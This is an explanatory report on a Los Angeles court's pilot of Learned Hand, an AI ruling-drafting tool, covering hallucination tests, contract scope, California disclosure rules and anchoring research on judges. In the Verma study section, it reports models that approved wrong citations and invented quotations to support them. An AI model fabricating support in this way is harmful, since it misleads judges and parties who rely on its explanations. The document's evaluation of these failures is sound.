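Independent researchers have tested comparable products and models from the same three suppliers. None of the tests described here included Learned Hand.

The best-known test, by Magesh and colleagues, is now old. They published their plan in advance, then tested commercial legal research tools that use retrieval. Sellers had marketed some of these tools as free of hallucinations. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the legal questions, counting answers that cited a real source that did not support them. In a separate study, general-purpose models without retrieval hallucinated at least 58% of the time.

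Ho, who co-wrote the Magesh study, reports with Martin that some specialist products still perform poorly. When asked to find every federal crime in the US Code, a Westlaw survey tool found fewer than half as many provisions as Google's Gemini Deep Research and invented 121. In August 2026, they asked the same Westlaw tool to compare 10 states' open meeting laws. For Pennsylvania, it analysed a pension statute instead, and it gave no answer for Tennessee. Claude Fable 5 also made mistakes, but its answers were substantially better for at least seven of the states.

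Ho and Martin want courts to test general models in their own secure environment, and these results support their case. The results are also mildly encouraging for Learned Hand, which builds on models from the suppliers whose general products did better. Ho and Martin also cite a blinded study in which contract law professors preferred AI answers to fellow professors' answers in about 75% of comparisons. The legal analysis in a draft may therefore be good, but a judge needs to know how often it is wrong and whether the machine check catches the errors.

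Verma's study is the closest to a test of that. He took about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from legal briefs and corrupted some of them, either by substituting a different case or by changing only the page number within the right case. Each model received the paragraph and the text of the cited source, and had to say whether the source supported the statement. These are the results on court opinions for a recent model from each of Learned Hand's suppliers:

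| Model | Wrong case caught | Wrong page caught | Good citations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 99% | 37% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning (OpenAI) | 100% | 60% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 100% | 56% | 11% |

The same three models did better on briefs, catching 54%, 82% and 83% of the wrong pages. A draft ruling is more like a court opinion, so the lower figures for opinions are probably the better guide.

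The models usually failed by accepting a page because it was on the right topic. In one example, the paragraph quoted a decision as saying that "statements must be analyzed in context", but Verma had changed the reference to a page about competition between Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 approved the citation and supplied a supporting quotation that was not on the page. It invented support like this in about two-thirds of the misses Verma examined. A judge who read the software's explanation without opening the source would be falsely reassured.

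Verma then told the models explicitly to confirm that the words appeared on the cited page. With that instruction, the models caught more errors but also flagged more good citations. In a draft with 40 citations, two of them unsupported, a check at Gemini 3.1 Pro's original rates would flag about four good citations and one of the two bad ones. The judge would have about five warnings to investigate and would not be warned about the other bad citation.

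I would not apply these rates directly to Deep Verify. A wrong page number is often a harmless mistake, and Verma uses it as a stand-in for the more serious error of misdescribing a case. Some of the altered pages may have supported the statement by chance, since legal analysts agreed with his labels only 84% to 88% of the time. Newer models have appeared since, and a product can combine several models and checks. Still, catching misdescribed cases is clearly a different skill from catching invented ones, so success at catching invented cases is poor evidence that a tool can catch misdescribed ones.

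Liu and colleagues tested a setup closer to a real product, in which the model could search legal databases and the web before deciding. They planted errors in excerpts from appellate briefs written before 2022 and added some AI-written case descriptions. GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, but only 41% of its warnings were correct. Claude Code, an Anthropic agent running Opus 4.8, found 63%, and 76% of its warnings were correct. Half of the brief excerpts contained a planted error. Real drafts should contain errors far less often, so a larger share of the warnings would be false in ordinary use.

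GPT-5 found 83% of the misrepresented holdings and 95% of the altered quotations, but only 53% of the wrong page numbers. Liu and colleagues attribute the weak result on page numbers largely to free databases, which often lack official page numbers. Verma's models still missed many wrong pages when he gave them the right text, so better access would solve only part of the problem.

Access to case law also affects false alarms. The test included 132 genuine citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free database, could not find, and GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of them. If the library in Learned Hand's closed universe has gaps, the software could mistake a genuine case for an invented one and warn a judge about a lawyer who had done nothing wrong. The company's public descriptions do not cover how complete the library is.

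The agents were useful despite these faults. They found more than 10 citation mistakes that the human authors of the original briefs had missed.

### The company's own tests

Learned Hand says it tests for accuracy and bias, but CalMatters found in May 2026 that the company had published no results, and none appear to have come out since. Before the Michigan Supreme Court signed its contract, its staff compared the tool's output with the court's past work, but the company's announcement gave no figures.

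Klapper told CalMatters that "we can test" his machine for bias "and people have tested it", which he considers an advantage over human judges. He said he was not claiming that the machine was unbiased.

Klapper is right that software is easier to test than a judge. A researcher could take a decided motion, change only the parties' names or whether one of them has a lawyer, and run it through the software hundreds of times to see whether the outcome shifts. A judge can't rule on the same motion hundreds of times with a fresh mind. But the public benefits only if it can see the results, and Klapper did not say who had run the tests, what they measured or what they found. The tests also need to be repeated whenever the company switches models, because the new one may behave differently.

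Deep Verify cannot replace such tests, because a draft that consistently gave companies the benefit of the doubt over customers could still cite real cases, quote them correctly and link every fact to the record.

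## Which cases the pilot covers

The court says it is testing the tool on civil motions that judges have already decided. CalMatters reports that the court's contract with Learned Hand also allows tests on pending cases and includes a roadmap for testing in the criminal, family and probate divisions. Neither the court nor the company appears to have published the contract, so its terms are known mainly from press reports and officials' comments.

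| Type of matter | What the contract allows | What the court says it is doing | What officials say about the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil motions already decided | Testing | Testing | Evaluation continues |
| Live civil cases | Testing | Nothing | Months or years away |
| Criminal motions to suppress evidence | Use of the tool | Nothing | Only when court leaders are "comfortable" |
| Criminal motions for post-conviction relief | Use of the tool | Nothing | The same, with no plans for racial bias claims |
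| Family and probate matters | Testing, under the roadmap | Nothing | Only when court leaders are "comfortable" |

### Decided motions and live cases

Public statements from March to June 2026 give different impressions of whether judges use the tool in live cases:

| Date | Speaker | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 18 March | Learned Hand, in its announcement with the court | The tool will help judges prepare for and manage "cases before them" |
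| 18 March | Court officials, in the Los Angeles Times | Judges must review and edit a draft before adopting it as a tentative ruling |
| 9 April | Riff, the supervising civil judge | The tool "might, someday" help with first drafts |
| 26 May | Slayton, the court's executive officer, in CalMatters | Six judges and their attorneys mainly use it for research, summaries and help with tentative rulings |
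| 26 May | A court spokesperson, in the same article | Testing uses decided motions and is separate from live cases |
| 18–19 June | Riff, in the Daily Journal and on Kabateck and Karnikian's podcast | Judges are not using it to write orders |

The March rule about editing drafts implies that judges use the tool on pending motions, because a judge would adopt a draft as a tentative ruling before the hearing.

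The statements are most simply reconciled if judges have used the tool only on decided motions and officials in March were describing a rule for later use. Slayton's account fits this reading, since a judge can ask for a practice draft on an old motion. The phrase "cases before them" would then describe the tool's intended use, and the newspaper's report that judges had "started using" it would accurately describe the testing.

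Another possibility is that judges began with live cases and the court pulled back after the publicity. But no official has described such a change, and three weeks after the announcement Riff was already describing first drafts as a future use.

Judges might also be using the tool's summaries and research in pending cases, and its drafting function only in decided ones. That would be consistent with Riff's June denials, which concern only the writing of orders. It would contradict the spokesperson's statement, unless the court counts only some of the judges' use as "testing".

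The first explanation fits best, but the court has left some doubt. It refused to tell CalMatters whether plaintiffs know that it is testing the tool on their cases. In *Los Angeles Superior Court*, a September letter replying to Kralik, Riff (2026) promised that human judicial officers would always make the decisions, a promise the court could keep whether or not judges used the tool in live cases. Comparing the upload dates in the software's records with the dates of the rulings would settle the question.

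A decided motion can still belong to an open case. Suppose the judge in the supermarket case denies summary judgment and then runs the same papers through the software as a test. If the draft favours the store, the judge has read an argument for the store that neither side has seen, before the trial. California judges can also reconsider their own interim rulings. The court could avoid the problem by using only closed cases, or by giving each judge another judge's motions. It has not said publicly whether it does either.

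The spokesperson said the court was "several months, if not years" from implementing this type of tool, even if testing went well. The contract lasts one year, so the pilot could end before a draft from the software reaches a litigant.

Kralik, the retired judge, is not reassured that the court is only testing the tool. He asks why it is paying about $300,000, and supplying court files and staff, to help a private company refine its product. He thinks the company should be paying the court. The description of Riff's interview with Kabateck and Karnikian calls Learned Hand a tool "the court is developing", which gives his view some support. But his objection is about who should pay for the testing. Parties are still better protected if the court finds the software's mistakes on old motions before using it on their own.

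### The criminal motions in the contract

The contract lists two kinds of criminal motion. One is a motion to suppress, in which a defendant asks the judge to exclude evidence that the police obtained through an unlawful search or seizure. For example, officers might stop a driver for speeding, open the trunk and find a gun. If the judge rules that they had no legal ground to open the trunk, the prosecution generally can't use the gun as evidence, and a charge of possessing it will probably fail.

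A ruling on a car search often depends on whether the judge believes the officer, who testifies at the hearing. A draft written from the papers before the hearing can set out the law, but it can't account for that testimony. Summary judgment is different because the judge decides it on written evidence, which the software can read.

In a motion for post-conviction relief, a convicted person asks a court to overturn the conviction or reduce the sentence. A habeas petition is one common form. The judge first reads the prisoner's papers and decides whether the claims, if true, would justify relief. If not, the judge can deny the petition without a hearing.

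This first stage takes place on paper, sometimes with a long trial record, so it suits software better than a motion to suppress does. It also has fewer safeguards. Many of these prisoners have no lawyer at this point, so there may be nobody to notice that a summary left out their best argument. Outside death penalty cases, a prisoner cannot appeal the denial of a habeas petition and must instead file a new one in the Court of Appeal.

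In March, KFI AM 640 reported that the contract allowed limited use for post-conviction relief, but that no criminal court was using the software. Slayton told CalMatters that the court would not extend the tool's use until it had evaluated the tool and found it effective in civil cases. Success in civil cases would be only partial evidence that the tool would work in criminal ones, since it could summarise contracts well and still misread a police report.

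Some of the court's judges did not know about the wider terms. Judge Jessner, who chairs the court's technology committee, said she had learned only recently that the tool might go beyond the civil division. She explained that ethical limits keep judges out of contract negotiations. That rule is reasonable for purchasing, but it meant the judges best placed to object to a use of the tool had no say in whether the contract should permit it.

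### The Racial Justice Act episode

California's Racial Justice Act, passed in 2020, lets people challenge a conviction or sentence on the ground that racial bias affected it, without having to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. A claim can rest on racially charged language at the trial, or on evidence that people of one race received harsher charges or sentences than others in a similar position. Lawmakers later extended the Act to older convictions, and CalMatters reports that the courts are handling a wave of claims.

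A prisoner files the petition directly with the court. If it appears to have merit, the court appoints a lawyer, both sides file briefs, and a judge holds an evidentiary hearing before deciding.

In March 2026, Judges Yvette Verastegui and Olivia Rosales, who lead the court's criminal branch, spoke to colleagues at a luncheon during their annual tour of the county's courthouses. According to a judge who attended, they said that Learned Hand could one day help with these petitions by generating tentative decisions on whether to deny them or let them advance. A second judge who remembered the presentation told CalMatters that he or she would not trust the tool even to summarise such a petition. The two judges who described the presentation spoke anonymously.

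Slayton and Klapper denied that the court had any plans to use the tool this way. A court spokesperson later confirmed that the contract permits it, "but that possibility has not commenced in any way." These statements are compatible, because two senior judges can raise an idea that the contract allows but nobody has planned to carry out.

Klapper had shown interest in such petitions elsewhere, however. When he asked Riverside County's court for its most painful work, he gave the Racial Justice Act as an example. He told CalMatters that the company would have to develop any tool for these petitions with the court and test it for bias, and that he was more hesitant about criminal cases because people's liberty is at stake.

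The first judge called the idea "outrageous" and said AI could never replace human judgment about complex social dynamics. Elizabeth Lashley-Haynes, a deputy public defender who specialises in these cases, said words with racial undertones are far beyond what AI could handle. That probably understates what AI can do. Current language models can often explain why a phrase is offensive, and a program could search thousands of pages of transcript for passages that a prisoner without a lawyer had missed. For example, the Act counts comparing a defendant to an animal as discriminatory language, and software could list every such comparison.

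After finding the passage, the judge must decide whether an objective observer would hear an appeal to racial bias in it. Possible bias in the software matters a great deal at this step. CalMatters notes that language models have a history of race and gender bias. It also cites COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of committing new crimes. In one analysis, COMPAS was more likely to label Black people as risks than white people with similar records. COMPAS works very differently from a language model, so it is weak evidence about Learned Hand, but it shows that software can bring bias into a criminal court.

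Testing for that bias would be unusually hard in these cases. In an ordinary civil dispute, a tester can change only the parties' names and see whether the result changes. That is not enough here because race is part of the claim, so changing it may properly change the result. The court would need another standard, such as a set of petitions that experienced judges had already assessed, and those judges might disagree.

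### Whether civil cases are the safe place to start

Nathan Hochman, the district attorney, reviewed the contract and told CalMatters that the two criminal motions were his "greatest concern". He describes civil cases as "everything other than liberty", but argues that if AI gets a criminal motion wrong, an innocent person could go to prison or a guilty one could go free. His office is a party to the county's felony cases and usually opposes motions to suppress, so he has an interest in how judges decide them, though he acknowledges that mistakes could hurt either side.

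The law also treats mistakes in criminal cases as worse than mistakes in civil ones. A prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, whereas most civil plaintiffs need only show that their claim is more likely true than not. The higher standard reflects a judgment that convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one. In an ordinary lawsuit over money, the law treats a mistake against either side as about equally bad.

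Hochman's division is too simple, though. Probate judges can appoint a conservator with power to decide where an elderly person lives, and family judges decide whether a parent may see a child. Neither kind of case is criminal, and the contract's roadmap includes both. Criminal courts also handle minor offences that end in a fine.

The civil motions in the pilot can have serious consequences too. A 45-year-old roofer who falls from a scaffold and can never do the work again might sue the scaffold's manufacturer for $2 million in lost earnings. If the manufacturer moved for summary judgment and the judge wrongly granted it, the roofer would lose his claim without a trial. He could appeal, and the Court of Appeal would review the motion afresh, without deferring to the trial judge. But an appeal can take more than a year, and he would have to support himself and pay for a lawyer in the meantime.

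In one respect, a faulty draft can be riskier in a civil case than in a criminal one. A criminal defendant who can't afford a lawyer has a right to one at public expense, and that lawyer can challenge a bad tentative ruling on a motion to suppress. The roofer has no such right, and if he is representing himself, he may not recognise the mistake in a ruling against him.

Class-action settlements can affect far more people. Suppose the lawyers on both sides agree to settle 40,000 warehouse workers' claims for unpaid overtime for $12 million. The workers' lawyers ask for a third, which leaves $200 per worker. If the claims were worth $1,500 each, approving the settlement would cost the workers $52 million, and most of them would never have spoken to a lawyer about it.

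At the approval hearing, the company wants to end the case and the workers' lawyers want the settlement approved, so both sides recommend it in their papers. Perhaps nobody has filed a brief explaining why $200 is too little. Ho and Martin's experiment with questions for oral argument suggests that a model tends to follow the emphasis of the briefs, which here would all support approval. The judge is supposed to protect the absent workers by independently assessing the strength of their claims. Workers can object, but under a 2018 California Supreme Court decision, they cannot appeal unless they formally join the case or ask the judge to set the judgment aside.

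Judges decide most civil motions on paper, and money can repair many of the mistakes. These are better reasons for starting with civil cases than the claim that little is at stake, which is hard to defend. Both apply well to a dispute over attorney fees. For the warehouse workers, though, a mistake is unlikely to be repaired unless somebody notices it before the settlement becomes final.

The choice between civil and criminal cases also matters much less while the court is testing only on decided motions. A draft on a suppression motion from a case that closed five years ago can't send anyone to prison, and comparing it with the actual ruling would show how the software handles criminal law. The danger Hochman describes begins when a judge reads a draft before ruling, and the roofer and the warehouse workers would face a similar danger once the court allowed live use in civil cases.

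## The rules on judges' use of AI, and what parties are told

California has a statewide rule and a statewide standard on generative AI in the courts, and neither requires judges to tell the parties that software drafted a ruling. Rule 10.430 of the California Rules of Court requires every court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy on its use. Standard 10.80 of the California Standards of Judicial Administration gives judges guidance on using generative AI to decide cases. The Judicial Council adopted both in July 2025, about seven months before the pilot began.

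### What the two texts require

A court may ban generative AI altogether. Any court that had not done so had to adopt a policy by 15 December 2025. The policy must cover court staff "for any purpose" and judicial officers for "any task outside their adjudicative role", such as drafting a speech or a budget. Standard 10.80 covers judicial officers' tasks within that role. The Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) contains both texts:

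| | Rule 10.430 | Standard 10.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Staff for any purpose, and judicial officers when they are not deciding cases | Judicial officers when they are deciding cases |
| Force | Each court's policy must include the terms below | Judicial officers "should" follow the terms below |
| Confidentiality | Put no nonpublic information into a public AI system | The same |
| Discrimination | Do not use AI to discriminate unlawfully | The same |
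| Accuracy | Take reasonable steps to verify AI material and correct errors | The same, including for material that others prepare for the judge |
| Harmful content | Take reasonable steps to remove biased, offensive or harmful content | The same, including for material that others prepare for the judge |
| Disclosure | Label any work provided to the public that consists entirely of AI output | Consider whether to disclose AI use in content for the public |

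Under rule 1.5 of the same rules of court, standards are recommended guidelines or goals, and the word "should" marks them as nonbinding. Ignoring Standard 10.80 therefore does not by itself break a rule. But Slayton, the court's executive officer, said in a statement that Riff quoted in April that judges "remain bound by Standard 10.80". That would be accurate if the court's own policy made the standard mandatory, and the state lets courts adopt stricter policies than Rule 10.430 requires.

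The confidentiality term applies only to a "public" system, which the texts define as one that lets anyone besides judicial officers and court staff see what the court uploads or use it to train AI. "Court staff" includes contractors, so Learned Hand's employees may qualify. But if the contract let any of the three companies that supply Learned Hand's language models read the court's files or train on them, a research attorney who uploaded a sealed exhibit could be breaking the court's policy. The definition exempts systems that a court "creates or manages", but that may not cover a product it pays another company to run.

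The accuracy requirement is narrower than first proposed. An early proposal from the Judicial Council of California would have required staff to review AI material for "accuracy and completeness". The council's Artificial Intelligence Task Force later removed the references to completeness and asked for "reasonable steps", so that it would be possible to tell whether someone had complied (task force report, in the council's *Minutes of Open Meeting*, 2025). In the supermarket case, a draft that cites the inspection log correctly but omits the time card could be accurate without being complete. The task force also strengthened the requirement by making people correct errors as well as look for them.

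### Why judges have guidance instead of a rule

The task force considered putting judges' decisions under the rule too. Six commenters wanted to ban AI from tasks such as writing opinions and orders, and another wanted to make the terms for judges mandatory. The task force left such limits to the California Code of Judicial Ethics, which binds judges and requires them to decide cases personally. It concluded that the code "likely" prohibits judges from having generative AI decide issues or write their opinions.

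That is stricter than anything in Standard 10.80, and it leaves open whether a judge who edits a draft written by software has had the software write the opinion. The task force thought few people would object to telling judges not to have ChatGPT draft an opinion. It was less sure about using AI to research and outline legal arguments. Learned Hand does research and also produces whole drafts, so it falls into both categories. The task force suggested that the state Supreme Court's judicial ethics committees were the right bodies to ask. The committees do not appear to have published an opinion on AI since.

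The task force also had a practical reason for not listing forbidden uses. One commenter proposed barring judges from using AI for any task that might affect the substance of a decision. The task force pointed out that this would rule out established legal research products and even a grammar checker built on a generative model. That is a good objection to the commenter's wording, but a ban on using AI to generate a decision's outcome or reasons would still allow both.

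### One tentative ruling under both texts

Suppose the court has allowed live use, and a research attorney uses Learned Hand to draft the tentative ruling in the supermarket case. The attorney is court staff, so the court's policy under Rule 10.430 covers this use of the tool. The attorney must take reasonable steps to check the draft, correct any errors and remove any biased content.

The judge then reads the draft and asks the software to rewrite the passage about the inspection log. Standard 10.80 applies to this step because the judge is deciding a case. The judge should take reasonable steps to verify both the new passage and the attorney's part, since the standard also covers AI material "prepared on their behalf by others".

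The task force acknowledged that this division could make it hard to tell whether a court must disclose AI use when a staff attorney wrote part of a ruling. It did not want to impose mandatory terms on judges, so it could have made the two texts match only by making disclosure optional for staff too, but it preferred to keep a narrow duty for staff. It also declined to define "adjudicative role", which leaves judges to decide whether a particular task falls under the rule or the standard.

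Judges in the pilot can also use the tool without an attorney. The standard alone then covers the drafting, and the only binding limits are the ethics code, other law and anything the court has added to its own policy.

### When a ruling needs a label

Rule 10.430 requires a label only if the final version of a work "consists entirely of generative AI outputs". The label must identify the system and describe how the court used it. The early proposal required a label if AI output made up a "substantial portion" of the work. Commenters asked whether that meant a percentage of the text or an important part of it. The task force thought it was too early to define the phrase because courts were only beginning to find uses for AI, so it changed the test to "entirely". It wanted the label to cover chatbots and other content that no person had created or edited.

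If the draft in the supermarket case is 2,000 words long and the attorney changes 10 of them, the software wrote 99.5% of the ruling, including the outcome. The court does not have to label that ruling, though it almost certainly would have had to under the early proposal.

| How the court produces the ruling | Does state policy require a label? |
|---|---|
| An attorney generates it, and the court posts it unchanged | Probably |
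| An attorney generates it, and the attorney or the judge changes a few words | No |
| A judge generates it alone, and the court posts it unchanged | No, but the judge should consider disclosure |
| An attorney generates a research memo, and the judge writes the ruling | No |

Under the test, an attorney who opens every source and finds nothing to correct may have to label the result, even though one who only skims the draft and replaces "however" with "but" does not. Los Angeles requires judges to edit a draft as well as review it, so a ruling that follows the court's instructions should never need a label.

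### The Los Angeles policy

Slayton said in April that the court had adopted AI policies for judges and staff. CalMatters, which collected courts' policies through public records requests, reports that the Los Angeles and Riverside policies require disclosure only if generative AI wrote an entire motion, decision or other document. The word "decision" suggests that the Los Angeles policy may extend the labelling duty to a ruling that a judge generates alone, which would go beyond Rule 10.430. But that wording comes from a journalist's summary, and the court does not appear to have posted the policy.

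The rest of the policy may closely resemble other courts' policies, since a court can comply with the rule by copying the council's model. The Santa Barbara Superior Court's *Generative AI Policy* (2025), for example, repeats the rule's definitions word for word. Sawicki (2026) reports in *Where Calif. State Courts Landed On Generative AI Use Rules* that most of the state's 58 superior courts have decided to allow generative AI. Any of them could require broader disclosure than the state does.

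Neither Riverside nor Los Angeles would tell CalMatters whether plaintiffs know about the testing. If Los Angeles is testing only on motions that have already been decided, as it says, the drafts never reach the public and Rule 10.430 does not require a label. But the rule did not prevent either court from answering CalMatters' question.

### Whether parties should be told

Kralik, the retired judge, wants judges to disclose their use of any program that "mimics judicial decision making". He argues that parties should not have to wonder whether a judge or a computer drafted their ruling. He also wants litigants to have access to the programs judges use. Lawyers can check a judge's research on Westlaw or Lexis because they can subscribe to the same services, but he sees no equivalent for a tool only the court can access.

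Disclosure could help a party contest a mistake. If the court posts a tentative ruling for the store at 3 p.m., the shopper's lawyer has less than a day to prepare for the hearing. If she knew that software had drafted the ruling, she might search the exhibits for evidence that both sides' separate statements left out, and find the time card. She could do that anyway, because she can read the ruling's reasoning whoever wrote it, so a bare statement that the court used AI would help her only a little. It would be more useful to know that the software had organised the evidence and proposed the outcome.

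A party might also need to know about a conflict of interest. If a customer sues Google in Los Angeles, the customer's lawyer would want to know that a Google model may have helped draft the ruling. Courts already have ways to keep a research attorney off a case involving a former employer, but a party can't object to a connection it hasn't been told about.

Voters have an interest as well, because California elects its superior court judges. In *Artificial Justice?*, written for the League of Women Voters in the Pasadena area, Zavala (2026) asks whether the public will know when a judge has used AI in a ruling. She suggests that voters ask judicial candidates for their views on the technology.

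The task force made the main case against broad disclosure, arguing that readers may take a label to mean that a document is unreliable or that no human worked on it, even if the label explains otherwise. A staff attorney who uses an AI research product from an established publisher may create no more risk than one who uses the same publisher's older software. Requiring disclosure of both might discourage attorneys from using good tools without giving the parties useful information. One superior court also told the task force that disclosure could sometimes be an "undue administrative burden".

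These arguments work well for grammar checkers and search tools, but less well for a tool that can propose who wins, because the parties have more reason to care about its use. Secrecy can cause mistrust too. CalMatters told readers in its headline, "You Won't Know if It's Looking at Your Case".

The court's comparison of the software with research attorneys suggests another argument against disclosure. Judges do not tell the parties which paragraphs an attorney drafted, because the judges answer for the whole ruling. If the comparison holds, a party has no more claim to know about the software than about the attorney. Oftring, the court's spokesman, drew the comparison in the Los Angeles Times to defend the use of AI, not to argue against disclosure.

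The comparison is fair as far as responsibility goes. But lawyers already know that research attorneys draft rulings, so not naming them misleads nobody. Lawyers can't assume that a judge is using software that six judges in one court are trying out. The court could largely fix this with a standing notice on its tentative rulings page, listing the courtrooms that use the tool and the tasks they give it. The notice would alert parties to possible conflicts without a warning on each ruling, but it would not show which rulings the software had drafted.

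A party who learns of the software's role only after losing has limited options. In August 2026 a federal court in Nevada held that judicial immunity barred a lawsuit accusing a state judge of delegating her ruling to AI, according to ComplexDiscovery's *California lawmakers have days to decide*. In California the party could still appeal or complain to the state's Commission on Judicial Performance. A draft is easiest to correct at the hearing, before it becomes an order.

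### The disclosure duty that lawmakers dropped

For a short time in 2026, a bill in the Legislature would have required judicial officers to disclose whether they, or anyone who helped research or draft a ruling, had relied on generative AI. Senator Tom Umberg's SB 574 began as a response to lawyers who filed invented citations, and amendments in June added the disclosure requirement for judicial officers. "We want to become transparent as to how AI is implemented in the courts," Umberg said, according to the Daily Journal's *AI ethics bill for courts moves ahead in Assembly committee* (2026). The Assembly Judiciary Committee approved the bill 7–0 on 30 June.

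That version would have covered every ruling in the table above, including the one a judge wrote from an AI research memo. It would also have covered a judge who relied on an AI search tool to find a single case. The task force had warned about that breadth.

The final bill omits the duty. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026), an analysis that mentions the Los Angeles pilot, describes an agreement to replace it with a requirement that the Judicial Council revisit Standard 10.80 every two years, but does not explain why. The governor signed the bill on 30 September, and the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) directs the council to "publicly revisit, and revise as necessary" the standard as generative AI develops. The council could use that review to recommend fuller disclosure, but a revised standard would still be a recommendation.

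Under the new law, arbitrators and lawyers will face much stricter rules than judges do. The law bars arbitrators, whom parties hire to decide disputes out of court, from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI. It also requires lawyers to tell the court when they use generative AI in any document they submit. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, before the pilot's one-year contract ends. From then on, the store's lawyer must tell the judge if they use AI to help write the summary judgment motion, while a judge who uses Learned Hand to help write the ruling need only consider telling the lawyer.

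The law might also apply to the court's own research attorneys, because it covers any attorney who uses generative AI "to assist in the practice of law". But lawmakers evidently had advocates in mind, and a court could argue that a memo to its own judge is not a document "submitted to the court". If the duty did apply, the attorney would have to tell the judge about the software, but neither would have to tell the parties.

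## How judges review a draft, and whether it sways them

The court requires judges in the pilot to review and edit any draft from Learned Hand before adopting it as a tentative ruling. The company now calls the output a "first draft", according to the Daily Journal. No draft becomes a ruling as long as the court tests the tool only on motions that have already been decided, so the requirement will matter most if the court allows judges to use the tool on pending motions.

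The court has not said publicly how long a review should take, whether the judge must open the sources that a draft cites, or whether anyone records the edits. A judge could comply by skimming the draft and correcting a sentence, or by rereading the whole file and rewriting half the ruling. Without a record of the edits, the court could not tell later which the judge had done.

Checking a draft for accuracy also differs from forming one's own view of the motion. Suppose the draft in the supermarket case is in the store's favor. The judge could confirm that the inspection log has an entry for 3:50 p.m. and that *Ortega v. Kmart* supports the sentence that cites it, and find no mistake, without having decided whether a jury could disbelieve the log. To decide that, she has to read the shopper's papers and weigh the evidence herself. Standard 10.80 calls only for the accuracy check, but the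 ethics code requires judges to form their own view.

### The anchoring objection

Critics of the pilot doubt that a judge who starts from a draft can decide independently of it. Hochman, the district attorney, said that when a clerk or assistant proposes a ruling before the judge has taken a position, it "greatly influences what the judge's position should be", KFI AM 640 reports. A Los Angeles judge outside the pilot, who spoke anonymously, said an AI draft influences even a judge who rejects it, because "psychologically that has become your reference point".

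Psychologists call this effect anchoring. It is the pull that a first answer exerts on a later judgment, even when the person means to judge afresh. The objection has three steps:

1. The judge sees the draft before forming a view of the motion.
2. The draft's result becomes the judge's starting point.
3. The judge then moves away from that starting point less than the law and the evidence warrant.

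The court has not announced any order for reading the papers and the draft, so the order depends on how each judge works. A judge who reads all the briefs first can form a view without the draft's influence, but gives up part of the time that the tool could save. Some judges will probably read the draft first. In Pakistan, researchers gave trial judges an assistant called JudgeGPT. About a fifth of the judges' prompts asked it for the best decision, or for legal reasoning or an opinion with little input from the judge, according to *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026).

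### Experiments on judges

Researchers have tested the second and third steps on judges for more than two decades, mostly with numbers. In 2001, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich reported an experiment on federal magistrate judges, who handle much of the preliminary work in federal courts. The judges read about an injured plaintiff and said how much they would award. Some first had to rule on a motion to dismiss the case for falling below $75,000, the minimum for a federal court to hear that kind of dispute. The motion had no merit because the injuries were obviously worth far more.

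Above the Law reports that the 66 judges who never saw the motion would have awarded an average of $1.25 million, compared with $882,000 for the 50 who ruled on it. Buck (2008) puts the difference at nearly 30%. This result particularly supports the anonymous judge's point, because a figure from a worthless argument still lowered the awards.

The same researchers later ran a larger series of studies with more than 600 judges in three countries. In one of these, Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015), in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, asked Canadian judges and newly elected New York judges to set damages for pain and suffering. Half of the judges also read a reminder that the law capped such awards, at about $330,000 to $370,000 in Canada and $750,000 in the New York version. The median awards, in each country's own dollars, were:

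| Judges | Who mentioned the cap | Without the reminder | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian | The defendant | $45,000 | $100,000 |
| Canadian | The plaintiff | $87,500 | $97,500 |
| Canadian | Neither side | $55,000 | $60,000 |
| New York | Neither side | $100,000 | $250,000 |

The cap more than doubled the New York judges' median award, though it should have made no difference because none of them wanted to award more than $750,000. The Canadian results are less uniform, with nearly all of the effect coming from the version in which the defendant mentioned the cap. Rachlinski and colleagues acknowledge that those judges may have taken the reminder as a hint that the defendant feared a large award.

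An inference like that can be sensible, and a judge might also move towards a draft because it shows what a competent reader of the file concluded. But *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes a 2006 experiment that inference cannot explain, in which experienced legal professionals tossed two dice and then adjusted a criminal sentence towards the total. Anchoring also appears outside hypothetical cases, and *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, cites evidence of it in real sentencing data.

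The evidence that numbers anchor judges is therefore strong, and it applies most directly to the parts of a draft that contain numbers. If the software proposed $4 million in fees for the lawyers in the warehouse workers' settlement, these experiments suggest that the judge's own figure would be closer to $4 million than it would have been without the proposal.

Summary judgment is harder to compare, because the answer is usually yes or no and the draft gives reasons for it. Those reasons could weaken the draft's influence, since a judge can test an argument but not a roll of the dice. They could also strengthen it. Martin, in *The AI Law Professor*, argues that an AI draft is an unusually seductive anchor because it looks just like a lawyer's work. He offers no experiment, but Rachlinski and Wistrich, in a summary in The Volokh Conspiracy, cite research in which meaningful, reasonable anchors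 influenced people more than misleading ones did. A plausible draft may well influence a judge more than an absurd number would, and whether that does harm depends on how often plausible drafts are wrong.

### Experiments with AI assistance

Few judges have worked from an AI draft, so there is little direct evidence of how they review one or whether it sways them. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that 30% of the judges surveyed had used AI for legal research, but only 1.8% had used it to draft documents for filing, such as orders.

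The most relevant experiment comes from work with the Los Angeles court on a different tool. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) studied lawsuits by companies that buy unpaid consumer debts. When the person being sued doesn't respond, the company can ask for a default judgment, and court staff check its papers against more than a dozen legal requirements. The court's research attorneys have about four minutes per case.

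The researchers and court staff designed a "Default Assistant", built on an OpenAI model, that marks each requirement as satisfied or not and quotes the evidence. They trained 66 law students in the task and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases and had up to 10 minutes for each.

Students with the assistant judged about 94% of the requirements correctly, compared with 88% for those without it, and they were 26% faster. They accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right, as the third step of the anchoring objection predicts. But they caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and it prevented more errors than it caused. On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, though the difference could be due to chance.

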